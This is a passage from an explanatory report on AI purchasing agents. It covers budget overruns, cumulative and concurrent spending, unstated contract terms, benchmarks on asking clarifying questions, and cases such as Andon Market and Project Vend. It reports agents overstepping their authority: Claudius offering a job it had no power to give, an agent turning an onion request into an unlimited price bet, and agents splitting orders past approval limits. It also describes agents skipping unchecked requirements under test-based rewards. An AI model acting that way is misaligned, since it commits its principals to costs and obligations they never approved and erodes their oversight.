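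A generous budget also made buyers bargain less. Models with a budget at or above the retail price tended to accept the seller's offer as soon as it fell within the limit. The average discount varied by almost nine percentage points across budgets. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a buyer who can pay only the wholesale cost needs a large discount to close a deal within budget. But every buyer was told to get the lowest possible price, whatever its budget, and a buyer who followed that instruction would not stop at the first affordable offer.

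The caterer's $50 limit could have this effect on an ordinary order of 200 units. If the seller would go down to $40 and the agent accepts $48, the caterer pays $8 more per unit than it had to, or $1,600 in total. A budget check would not catch this, because the order comes to $9,600, which is under the $10,000 the limit implies.

The experiment also left out costs that matter in real contracts. The researchers told GPT-4o to record only the price of the main product and to ignore insurance, warranties and accessories. In one sample message, a seller offers a car for $15,500 and an extended warranty for another $1,200. A buyer with $16,000 who took both would owe $16,700, but the study would record a purchase within budget. The published rates may therefore miss part of the spending.

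There is little direct evidence on 2026 models. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists budget violations among the errors that "pose significant financial risks in autonomous transactions", but it cites Zhu and colleagues for them rather than a newer count. It tries to train discipline into the model itself by rewarding good outcomes in practice negotiations, whereas some earlier systems left bidding to separate software. Liang and Xu include whether an agent avoids costly errors among the things a company still needs to know before relying on it to negotiate.

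The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and the worst results came from an old model and a very small one. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a leading 2026 model with a single clear price limit would probably break it less often. This is an inference, and it doesn't cover the small, cheap models that a company might choose for routine purchases. Even GPT-4o-mini's low rate of 0.36% would produce about one over-budget deal a week at 40 negotiations a day.

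### Many orders, each within its limit

An agent that never breaks a limit can still spend far more than its principal intended, because the limit may apply to the wrong quantity. Suppose a company lets its agent place orders of up to $500 without approval. The agent places 40 orders a day, and it takes five days for anyone to notice a problem. The most it can have committed by then is:

$500 per order × 40 orders a day × 5 days = $100,000

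All 200 orders passed the check, so in practice the $500 limit allowed the agent to spend $100,000. The manager who approved the limit probably thought it gave the agent only a small amount of authority.

That figure is a ceiling, and the likely loss is much lower. If one order in ten is unnecessary and the average order is $300, five days of buying wastes 200 × 0.1 × $300, or $6,000. The ceiling is useful because it shows how much the company could lose if it is unlucky. It grows in proportion to the time before someone notices the problem. A company that relies on its bank account to spot overspending, and pays invoices 30 days after ordering, could have $600,000 in commitments before the first payment leaves the account.

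A budget in a prompt has a similar weakness, because the number does not go down as the agent spends money. If the agent spends its full $10,000 budget on Friday, a new session on Monday begins with $10,000 again unless the software keeps a running total and shows it to the model. Over ten such sessions, the agent could spend $100,000 without breaking the instruction as written.

Order limits can also lead an agent to split a purchase. If the ordering software rejects a $2,000 order, the model reads that rejection before its next step and may place four $500 orders to complete the task. Human employees also split purchases to get around approval rules, so auditors look for it. An agent could do the same without intending to evade the rules, simply because the smaller orders go through.

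#### Negotiations that run at the same time

Software can run dozens of negotiations at once, each in a separate session with its own copy of the instructions, while a person usually bargains with a few suppliers and knows which one is about to agree. Suppose the caterer's agent asks each of five suppliers for 200 cases, and each session may spend $10,000. Every session checks the budget, finds that nothing has been spent, and makes an offer. If three suppliers accept, the caterer has bought 600 cases for up to $30,000.

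Programmers call this a race condition. It happens because other sessions can act between the check and the commitment. This gap matters more in negotiation than in ordinary shopping because an offer stays open until the other side replies or the buyer withdraws it. With five offers of $10,000 open, the caterer could owe $50,000 even though its records show no orders. A reliable figure for what the caterer could owe would include the offers that suppliers can still accept.

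A limit can also change while the agent is bargaining. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Technical problems stretch the negotiation over a few days, during which the company corrects a mistake in the limit, lowering it to $10,000 in the system that controls the agent's permissions. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the seller is another company, the buyer can't simply reverse the order and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

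#### Orders the agent has forgotten

An agent's context window can easily hold the record of one purchase but may not hold months of them. When the record grows too long, the software has to drop or summarise the older parts, and a new session may start without them. The agent then depends on whatever the company's systems show it, and these often display stock on the shelf more prominently than stock on its way.

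Suppose the caterer's agent checks the storeroom every working day and orders ten cases of gloves at $50 each when stock is low. Delivery takes ten working days. If the agent has no record of its earlier orders, it finds stock low each day and places another $500 order. By the time the first cartons arrive, it has ordered 100 cases for $5,000, which is half a year's supply, even though each order was reasonable given what the agent could see. Conventional stock software avoids this by counting goods on order as well as those in the storeroom, and an agent would need to check that total before each purchase.

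#### Contracts counted by their first payment

Software that checks a purchase has to compare some number with the limit. A single delivery has an obvious number, but a contract that runs for years has several. The glove deal covers 1,000 cases a year for three years at $40. If the seller bills monthly, the caterer's checks could produce these results:

| What the check looks at | Amount in the glove deal | Limit | Result |
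|---|---|---|---|
| Price per case | $40 | $50 | Passes |
| First monthly payment | $3,333 | $10,000 | Passes |
| First year's payments | $40,000 | $10,000 | Fails |
| Whole contract | $120,000 | $10,000 | Fails |

The caterer's instruction gave a unit price, so a literal check would use the first row and approve the deal. A check on the amount due now would also approve it, because the first payment is one thirty-sixth of the commitment. Only a check that multiplies price by quantity and duration would find the $120,000 total. That check also needs the $10,000 limit, which the manager implied but never wrote.

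These errors can multiply one another. If the $500 limit in the earlier example applies only to the first payment, and every order is a three-year contract billed monthly, each order commits $18,000 and the same 200 orders commit $3.6 million. A real agent is unlikely to buy only three-year contracts, but even one commits as much as 36 ordinary orders at the $500 limit. Most companies first think of a spending cap as the remedy, and how much it helps depends on whether it covers the first payment, the full contract or the total across all orders.

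### Andon Market, a shop with an AI buyer

The best-known public case of an agent buying too much is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI models by having them run businesses, opened the shop on 10 April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star. It found contractors and painters, hired staff and chose the stock.

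Luna could order many things without asking. Its post *On Running a Real Business*, from the shop's second week, lists tinned seafood and greeting cards among the orders that no human approved first. But in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna, speaking through its voice interface, gave big capital expenditures as an example of decisions that went to people at Andon Labs for approval. Like the order limit described above, this arrangement left small purchases to the agent and sent large ones to a person.

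The candles made the shop famous, but news reports describe the problem differently. The New York Times reporter found candles in all shapes, sizes and smells, and wrote that Luna "cannot stop ordering candles". A milder Bloomberg report, reprinted in Accounting Today as *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, describes too many types of scented candle and adds that Luna's creators considered it "pretty decent" at managing inventory. If Luna kept reordering candles it already had, it was failing to keep track of its orders; if it bought too many kinds, it showed poor judgement, which is common among human shopkeepers too. The published accounts don't include an order history that would show which description is closer.

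The 1,000 toilet-seat covers are a clearer case, though perhaps not of overspending. Luna ordered them for the employees' bathroom and then listed them for sale. Paper covers come in packs of hundreds and cost very little, so the order may have been sensible. The mistake was listing them for sale, when the agent no longer connected them with the reason for buying them. The New York Times report cites this as an example of Luna's poor memory, which the founders had criticised.

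Memory was still a problem four months later. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that it had forgotten the policy it wrote itself. An agent that forgets its own policy can also forget what it has ordered. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs also divides the work in its businesses between a lead agent and sub-agents for procurement, customers and logistics. This means information about an order can be lost in more places.

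Bottled water is the best example of accumulated spending at the shop. According to Luna's answers in the Sherwood News interview, it had kept reordering water without analysing whether the shop needed it. Leah Stamm, who handles financial operations at Andon Labs, questioned the purchases, and the shop then cancelled the recurring order and offered free tap water. A language model's explanation of its own past behaviour is weak evidence, and this one may have been a polished answer to a question about mistakes. Still, it fits the pattern exactly, because each order was small, no limit was in danger, and the spending stopped only when a person asked about it. Andon Labs has seen odd orders elsewhere too. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays that baristas at the company's Stockholm café set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for them.

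#### Overspending or an ordinary bad business?

By late April, the shop had lost about $13,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes the local news site SFGate, reports that the original $100,000 was down to $60,000 by September. The shop's other costs suggest that the agent's excessive buying does not account for the full $40,000 drop.

Rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 for five months. That nearly equals the fall in Luna's balance, but press reports do not establish whether the rent came out of Luna's account. The shop also has staff at $22 to $24 an hour, and one person at the lower rate for eight hours a day costs about $5,300 a month. Andon Labs formally employs them, so their wages may not come out of Luna's money either. Computing is a further expense, and according to the SFGate article, the shop's revenue was "lagging far behind the AI token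 cost to operate".

The balance is also a poor measure of purchases because sales go back into it. An agent could buy $60,000 of stock and sell some of it for $20,000, and its balance would fall by the same $40,000 as that of an agent that bought half as much stock and paid wages and rent. Telling the two apart would require a list of orders, with the stock on hand and recent sales at the time of each. Monitors in the shop show its sales to the dollar, but the press accounts give no figure for the candles.

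Weak sales explain a great deal. Luna told Sherwood News that its target margin was in the mid-30s, so about 35% of the selling price would be left after paying for the goods. At that margin, the shop needs sales of about $21,400 a month, or $714 a day, to cover the rent alone. Bloomberg reports that, by Luna's accounting, the shop had to make around $500 a day to break even. If that meant $500 in sales, the shop would have about $5,250 a month left after paying for the goods, which is less than the rent. If it meant $500 after paying for the goods, the shop would need sales of more than $1,400 a day. An article in *IEEE Spectrum* describes an employee who, about an hour into his shift, had seen two customers, neither of whom bought anything.

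Some of the shop's difficulty in selling came from the experiment's design. The founders left out price tags so that customers would have to talk to Luna, which quoted prices through a telephone handset. SFGate's reporter wasn't allowed to buy a soda from the employee in the shop and had to order it from Luna, which at first misheard the brand name as a lollipop. These choices make sense for a demonstration of AI but not for a shop that needs customers. SFist, another local news site, also notes that new shops don't normally make a profit in their first months.

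There is no human-run shop with the same rent and odd checkout to compare with, so nobody can say how much worse Luna did than a person would have. Luna appears to have repeatedly bought things the shop did not need, but most of the loss probably came from fixed costs and a lack of customers. Luna also stayed within its total budget, with $60,000 left after five months. Andon Market is therefore weak evidence of runaway spending. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions "large unnecessary orders", but a bank balance of $100,000 limited their size, at least for goods that Luna paid for immediately.

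Humans made the largest known commitment at the shop. Petersson and Backlund signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, for a total of $270,000, or 2.7 times the budget they gave their agent.

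## Why do agents break constraints and accept terms that nobody mentioned?

The caterer's agent overspent partly because nobody had given it a total budget. Instructions leave out most of the limits that matter in a purchase, and many of these aren't about money. The kitchen manager who ordered the gloves didn't say they must be safe for handling food, or that the company never signs multi-year supply contracts. A colleague in the purchasing office would have known both.

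### Why instructions are always incomplete

People leave out what they expect the listener to know. The philosopher Paul Grice described this as a rule of conversation, the maxim of quantity, under which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of tests for coding agents, applies the maxim to people who write tasks for software. They routinely omit requirements they think any reader would infer, much as customers don't mention features they take for granted.

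A longer instruction helps only up to a point, because many constraints become relevant only when a seller proposes something. The manager had no reason to think about contract length until a seller offered three years. Other constraints are written down, but the agent can't access them. *Contract2Plan* (2026), which concerns purchasing plans for manufacturers, lists places where a company's existing purchase terms may appear: master agreements, exhibits, addenda, tender attachments, catalogues, emails and internal policies.

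An agent that pursues only the stated goal can give up everything else to reach it. Suppose the caterer's agent ranks offers by price alone. Its ranking ignores a three-year commitment to buy or a missing warranty. But the seller values a long contract and will cut the price to get one, so the offer with the commitment ranks higher. Bargaining therefore tends to make the unmentioned terms worse for the buyer, because conceding them doesn't lower the agent's score.

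A language model has learned from many contracts and complaints about contracts, so it has some idea of what buyers usually want and will often protect things that nobody mentioned. Training can weaken this tendency. According to *TestJack*, coding agents may recognise an implicit requirement and skip it anyway, because test-based rewards give no credit for behaviour that no test checks. If a company judges a purchasing agent on savings, the agent could likewise learn to skip requirements that nobody stated.

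### The duplicate snowboard

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings on behalf of employees. Claude first asked each employee what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. These interviews took less than ten minutes and didn't always produce much detail. Anthropic put the answers into each agent's instructions, and after that the agents never consulted the employees, even during a bidding war.

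When the participants met to hand over their goods, one of them received a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had modeled someone's taste so accurately from so little information. But the agent either had no record of what he owned or failed to use it. The things people own are a good guide to what they like, so an agent that predicts taste well will tend to pick duplicates unless it also has a list of what its owner has.

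A stronger model would probably not have helped. In the market where trades were real, every agent already ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. Asking "Do you already have one?" would have prevented the purchase, but the experiment's rules didn't allow it. Anthropic doesn't recommend running agents this way outside an experiment. Companies have the same problem on a larger scale, for example when an agent buys software licences that another department already pays for.

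### The onion contract

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by an agent called Claudius, with a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. A product engineer asked Claudius to set a price immediately for onions that would be bought in bulk in January.

Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant. It had found wholesale prices of 50 to 80 cents a pound and proposed to lock in 65 cents for 400 lb, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If the market price was above 65 cents, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was below, the engineer would pay the shop. The agents were ready to go ahead when another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for "the initial overreach".

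The Act is narrower than Anthropic's the description, which says it bans contracts of this kind. It forbids contracts for the future delivery of onions that are "made on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", meaning an exchange, according to the text in Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024). The two parties were dealing in an office rather than on an exchange, so the Act may not have applied, although other US rules on derivatives might have. The employee was still right to intervene, because neither agent had considered whether the contract was legal.

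The deal was also a poor one for the shop. The $260 was only a reference amount. The shop would owe any rise above 65 cents a pound, multiplied by 400 lb, with no upper limit. If onions reached $2 a pound, it would owe $540. In return, the shop received no fee and sold no onions. The engineer had asked about buying onions in advance, which is an ordinary purchase, and Seymour Cash turned the request into a bet on the price.

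Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

The onion and snowboard failures need different remedies. Only the owner could say which snowboard he had, so the agent needed to ask him. The law on onions is public and very probably in a language model's training data, but neither agent connected it with the deal, so neither would have asked about it.

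### Inferring and asking in recent tests

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this difference. It gives agents 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with an invented owner, along with a record of 3,051 things the owner has done. Each task leaves out some details. The agent can work out some of them from the record, such as which restaurant the owner usually books. For others, such as the number of guests tomorrow, it has to ask the owner, who is played by a language model.

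The best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right in 47.7% of the tasks. It made 76.3% of the decisions correctly when the answer was in the record and 51.3% when it had to ask. Tasks had an average of 0.89 details that only the owner knew, but the agent asked an average of 0.35 questions per task.

Ning and colleagues also read through failed attempts by two other models. Sometimes the agent noticed that a detail was missing and guessed. In other cases, it didn't treat the detail as a decision. For example, an agent that had to book a round trip without being told the dates kept the ones the app had filled in. A seller's standard contract works in a similar way for a procurement agent, because the seller has already filled in every box.

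The agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when an obstacle stopped them, such as a preferred option that was no longer available. The glove order had no obstacle because the seller was willing to supply the gloves. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, became much better at inferring habits when it had the full history of records, but the share of owner-only details it asked about fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. Connecting an agent to a company's files could therefore teach it the company's habits but make it less likely to ask about things the files don't contain.

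*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested agents on 205 scenarios in which the agent could not ask about an unstated requirement but could discover it by inspecting its environment. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's earphones so that each person can listen with one. The agent has to connect the earphones and also switch the sound to mono, or each listener will hear only one stereo channel. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. The test overstates how often agents fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. In their analysis of 156 partial failures, which is more useful for procurement, a common fault was acting on the first information available without checking for more, such as a calendar clash.

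Agents also fail on requirements that users do state, and unstated ones aren't always the main problem. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users with different backgrounds reword 74 web tasks. Across nine models, average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the reworded ones. Requirements that the user had never raised fully explained only 17.1% of the cases that lost points. In 59.9%, the agent got wrong something the user had asked for. If the kitchen manager had written "no contracts longer than a year", the agent would have been less likely to accept a three-year contract, but it could still have made a mistake.

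### Would it help if agents asked more?

Ning and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, adding a stage in which the agent had to look for gaps and ask about them before starting. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, and it got 82.0% of the owner-only details right, up from 41.5%. It also asked far more often, sending 1.37 messages per task instead of 0.24, and a smaller share of its requests drew out something new and necessary (42.5%, down from 60.4%).

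Li and colleagues got no benefit from a similar change. When they required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question, its completion rate on the reworded tasks fell from 0.434 to 0.421. Differences between the two studies help explain the results. Ning and colleagues told the agent to search for gaps, and they had built the tasks so that each gap had a definite answer. Li and colleagues only required a question, most of the losses in their study had other causes, and in their main experiment only 24% of the agents' questions concerned something the user had left out. The scoring may also have contributed to the poor result. On some tasks, the simulated user answered with new wishes that weren't in the original instructions, and the agent lost points if it followed them.

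#### When to ask

The timing of a question also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at different points in the agent's work. On one set of tool-using tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal solved 40% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Agents that learned it after 10% of the work solved 78%, almost as many as with full instructions from the start. Those that learned it after 30% of the work solved 50%, and after 70% the information no longer helped. Missing input, such as which data to use, still helped somewhat when supplied as late as halfway through.

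On their own, the models asked questions too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Asking everything at the start doesn't work either, because some gaps appear only once the agent has begun the task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each missing three to five pieces of necessary information. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and 11% when it could read only the task description. Its success rate was 90.7% with all the information and 39.3% when it had to decide for itself what to ask.

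The agent should ask the company about the quantity and total budget before it contacts any supplier, since the rest of the purchase depends on them. It can ask about side terms only once it has seen the seller's offer, and it has to do so before accepting, because acceptance may commit the company to those terms.

#### What an interruption costs

We can use Sonnet 5's results to roughly estimate the cost of interruptions. Suppose a company's agent places 40 orders a day, as in the earlier example, and a manager takes two minutes to answer each message. The extra stage would add about 45 messages and 90 minutes of work a day, and about six more orders would come out right. That is 15 minutes per corrected order, or about $10 if the manager's time costs $40 an hour. The figures are only an illustration, because the results come from phone tasks, not purchases. But they suggest that the extra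 stage is well worth paying for when it might prevent a bad contract, though not when the only risk is the wrong brand of paper towel.

In the glove order, asking the manager would have taken two minutes of the manager's time, at a cost of $1.33. Even if the caterer could get out of the contract by paying the $9,000 in damages estimated earlier, the question was worth asking if there was a one-in-6,000 chance that the answer would change the decision.

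A manager who gets 55 messages a day will also start approving them without reading, so the quality of the questions matters more than the number. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that results on programming tasks often stopped improving, or got worse, as agents asked more questions. A model trained to ask relevant questions that the user could answer did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. In procurement, the user may not know the answer. The kitchen manager knows how many gloves the kitchens use but probably not whether the company can accept a liability cap, and a busy person may guess. The simulated users in these tests were always available and usually had the right answer, so asking will probably help less in a real office.

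Companies also influence how often an agent asks questions, sometimes without meaning to. *LHAW* (2026), the source of the tasks that Gulati and colleagues used, included tests that changed how much of a burden the agent believed a question would be. An instruction such as "don't bother the kitchens unless you have to" also implies that questions are a burden.

### The terms besides price

Human negotiators neglect side terms too. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), pairs of negotiators agreed on a sale, typically for about $2,500. Only 8 of 83 agreements in one group and 12 of 75 in the other contained anything besides the price. In the second group, a language model then interviewed the participants and drafted a fuller proposal for each pair. All 75 drafts included other terms, most often the closing date, the payment arrangements and the details of the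 transfer, and 73 kept the agreed price. The most common wish, raised in 109 of the 152 interviews, was for public recognition or promotion. Software can therefore be good at finding and writing down side terms if that is its task, but an agent told to get a low price has a different task.

The following terms are common in supply contracts, and any of them can make a cheap purchase expensive.

| Side term | What it can cost the buyer |
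|---|---|
| Minimum purchase | The buyer pays for a set quantity even if it needs less |
| Automatic renewal | The contract continues for another period unless the buyer cancels by a certain date, often months in advance |
| Exclusivity | The buyer can't go to another supplier, even if this one is late or has become expensive |
| Payment date | A buyer that pays in advance has less cash and can't hold back payment for faulty goods |
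| Warranty | If the seller disclaims it, the buyer bears the cost of faulty goods |
| Liability cap | If contaminated gloves ruin a $30,000 banquet, the seller may owe only the price of the gloves |
| Delivery terms | They decide who pays for freight and who bears the loss if goods are damaged on the way |

Some of the most valuable terms are not in any contract. A supplier may have taken back unopened cartons for years because its sales representative gets on well with the caterer's kitchen manager, or its driver may know to come before the lunch service. An agent that compares suppliers' prices will switch to a rival to save $1 a case, and the caterer will lose these favours, which the agent had no record of. US courts can use two companies' past dealings to interpret a contract between them, but clear written terms usually override those dealings, and a new supplier does not have to continue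 the old one's favours.

#### When the lowest price is the worst deal

A buyer can put side terms and price on the same scale by giving each term a value in money. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, score contracts in this way:

Buyer's score = value of the goods − price + value of the side terms

A term that burdens the buyer has a negative value. Suppose the caterer has three offers for 200 cases of gloves, which are worth $50 a case to it, or $10,000. Offer A includes delivery and refunds for faulty cases. Offer B charges $3 a case for delivery. Offer C also charges $3 a case for delivery, gives no refunds, and renews for another year unless the caterer cancels 90 days in advance. The caterer expects 4% of the cases to be faulty. It estimates a 25% chance that nobody will remember to cancel, and getting out of the renewed contract would cost $2,000, so it values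 the renewal clause at minus $500.

| | Offer A | Offer B | Offer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per case | $48 | $46 | $43 |
| Price of 200 cases | $9,600 | $9,200 | $8,600 |
| Delivery | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| Faulty cases without a refund | $0 | $0 | $344 |
| Risk of an unwanted renewal | $0 | $0 | $500 |
| Full cost | $9,600 | $9,800 | $10,044 |
| Buyer's score | $400 | $200 | −$44 |

Ranking the offers by full cost reverses their order by price. An agent that looks only at price would choose C and report saving $1,400 against the $50 limit, although the caterer would have been slightly better off buying nothing.

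The result depends heavily on the one in four chance of forgetting to cancel, which is a guess. If the caterer were certain to cancel in time, C would cost $9,544 and become the best offer. C beats A only if the chance of forgetting is below 2.8%. That chance depends on how well organised the office is and isn't in any database, so the agent has to ask a person or assume a figure.

Adding up the cost of each term separately can also mislead, because some terms multiply each other's cost. A three-year term costs the caterer little if it can order as few gloves as it likes. A one-year minimum of 1,000 cases means paying $32,000 for 800 cases it doesn't need that year. With both clauses, the caterer pays $96,000 for surplus cases over the three years.

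#### How agents handle deals with several terms

Telling an agent how much each term matters doesn't guarantee a good deal. Liu and colleagues gave each agent its own values for terms such as delivery speed, return policy and length of lease. The agents nearly always reached an agreement, but their deals captured only 57% to 67% of the value the two sides could have created together. They seldom found trades in which one side gives up something it barely cares about for something it values.

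Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had agents negotiate catering contracts lasting several weeks, with changing ingredient prices, spoilage and lost deliveries. Of 162 negotiations between three 2026 models, 159 ended in agreement, and 15.1% of the deals could be expected to leave at least one side worse off than it would have been without one. The agents did well when nothing unexpected could happen. In one of the most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced deals that helped both sides on average.

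Those agents made the opposite mistake to the one in the glove order by leaving out clauses they needed. Unless the researchers prompted them, they didn't specify what should happen after a short delivery, such as a smaller next payment or an equivalent substitute. Prompting produced more of these clauses but did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

There is some evidence that agents notice outrageous terms. Liu and colleagues had a scripted buyer offer the full asking price but add an extreme condition, such as a right to refunds for a century. Seller agents based on GPT-5.4 and an open Qwen model consistently refused. The test was small, and we can infer little from it about the glove order, because a three-year supply contract with a yearly minimum is normal and is wrong only for this buyer.

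### When both sides send standard forms

Sellers often put side terms in standard forms and send them with every quotation or confirmation. Buyers have their own forms, and the two rarely match. Lawyers call the resulting dispute the battle of the forms.

Under the older common law rule, an acceptance had to match the offer exactly. If the caterer ordered 200 cases and the seller's confirmation added an automatic renewal, the confirmation was a counter-offer. When the caterer then took delivery without objecting, it accepted the seller's terms by its conduct. The party that sent the last form therefore usually won, so this is known as the "last shot" rule. LexisNexis' *Contract Drafting Advice: The Battle of the Forms Demystified* calls the outcome unjust and arbitrary, and says the rule's replacement may have made matters worse.

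The replacement for sales of goods in the US is section 2-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states enact with small variations. It can be applied in steps:

1. A clear and timely acceptance creates a contract even if it adds or changes terms, unless the sender makes its acceptance expressly conditional on the other side's agreement to them. New York State Senate's *Additional Terms in Acceptance or Confirmation* (2014) gives this wording.
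2. The added terms are only proposals. Between merchants, which for this purpose includes almost any business, they become part of the contract automatically, with three exceptions. They drop out if the offer limited acceptance to its own terms, if they would materially alter the contract, or if the other side objects within a reasonable time.
3. If the forms don't create a contract but both companies behave as if they had one, the contract consists of the terms on which the forms agree. The Code's default rules fill the gaps, as the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-207* provides.

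The rules are less clear for terms that contradict each other, such as payment in 30 days on one form and 60 on the other. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-207* applies the second step to "additional or different terms", but the standard text of that step mentions only additional terms. Many courts drop both conflicting terms and use the Code's default. Many cross-border sales fall under a UN convention that stays closer to the last shot rule.

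Suppose the caterer's agent had sent a purchase order for 200 cases at $45, and the seller had replied with a confirmation that added a minimum of 1,000 cases a year for three years. The minimum would materially alter the deal, so it would not become part of the contract. A court might decide that a reply with such a different quantity was not an acceptance. If the seller then delivered 200 cases and the caterer kept them, the caterer would have to pay for them. The Code has default rules on delivery, payment and warranties, but none that would impose a three-year minimum.

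Section 2-207 protects a buyer that stays silent about the terms in the seller's form, as busy people usually do. An agent tends to answer everything it receives, and if it replies "Confirmed, thank you, we agree to the terms below", the caterer has accepted those terms and lost the protection. A line in every purchase order that limits acceptance to the buyer's own terms would help, but only when the buyer makes the offer.

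### The clause that bound the caterer

In the actual glove deal, the seller's bot made the offer and the caterer's agent accepted it without changes. There were no conflicting forms, so section 2-207 doesn't help the caterer, and the result depends on the offer's wording.

The minimum of 1,000 cases a year caused the damage, and the three-year term tripled it. Without the minimum, a three-year term would have been harmless. If the seller had promised to hold the price at $40 for three years, the caterer would have owed money only for what it chose to order. If the caterer had agreed to buy all its gloves from this seller for three years, it would have bought about 600 cases at its normal rate of use and paid $24,000. With the yearly minimum, it owed $120,000 for 3,000 cases.

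All three versions have the same price and length but differ in who has promised what, so an agent that extracts only the price and length can't tell them apart. The agent could have asked the seller for the $40 price without the minimum. The seller would probably have refused, since the volume was its reason for the discount, and the agent would then have had to choose between paying a higher price for 200 cases and asking the kitchen manager.

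## Why do agents order goods that cannot be stored, used or delivered in time?

Even if the caterer had been happy with the contract, the gloves would not have fit in its storeroom. The first year's delivery is 1,000 cases, and the storeroom holds 200.

Human buyers pick up this kind of physical context by working in the building, where they see the storeroom and hear drivers complain about the back entrance. People seldom write down what they can see, so an agent that has only written information often lacks this context.

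### What a delivery depends on

A small company's purchase can fail because of any of these facts:

| Physical fact | Where an agent could find it | Why the record may be missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Floor plans, stock software, a photo from staff | Small firms rarely measure their storerooms, and the free space changes with every delivery |
| Equipment | Lease, asset list, manuals | Lists show what a kitchen has, not what it lacks |
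| Shelf life | Label, product data sheet | It depends on how the buyer stores the goods and how old they are on arrival |
| Lead time | Quotation, past deliveries | Quotations are often optimistic, and holidays and shortages change the real figure |
| Order deadline | Supplier's terms, account emails | Deadlines vary by supplier and weekday, and staff keep them in their heads |
| Pack size and units | Catalogue, past invoices | "One" can mean a glove, a box or a case, and suppliers change their packs |
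| Compatibility | Manuals, past purchases | Staff know which lids fit which cups and have no reason to record it |
| Delivery access | Delivery forms, building manager | Opening hours change, and companies keep door codes out of shared files for security |

An old record can be worse than none, because it gives the agent no reason to ask. Lead time is a good example. A buyer should reorder when its stock, including goods on order, falls to this level:

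Reorder level = daily use × lead time + safety stock

The caterer uses 200 cases of gloves over about 250 working days, or 0.8 a day. If delivery takes ten working days and the caterer wants four cases in reserve, it should reorder when stock falls to 12 cases (0.8 × 10 + 4). But if the supplier now takes 20 working days and the record still lists ten, those 12 cases run out after 15 days and the kitchens have no gloves for five working days.

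People also make mistakes with units. The coffee trade article *The café run by AI just ordered 3,000 pairs of gloves* (Qahwa World, 2026) gives the order as 3,000 pairs in its headline but 3,000 gloves, half as many, in its summary. A case of disposable gloves often contains ten boxes of 100, so a buyer who confuses boxes with cases gets ten times as many gloves as it needs, or a tenth.

### An AI manager in Stockholm

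The gloves in that headline went to the Andon Café in Stockholm. Andon Labs, the company behind Andon Market, rented the premises and gave the lease to an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. AP's May 2026 report *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* described Mona as in charge of almost everything except making and serving the coffee. According to AP, Mona's instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them.

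Mona did well with paperwork. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which retells Andon Labs' account, Mona turned the lease into a prioritised list of tasks, including food registration and the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. It advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two baristas. AP reports that it also set up contracts for electricity and internet. AP could not establish how long the experiment would last, so a contract with a long fixed term could continue after the café closes.

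The café opened on 18 April, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026). It took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes redeemable for free coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

#### Eggs, tomatoes and bread

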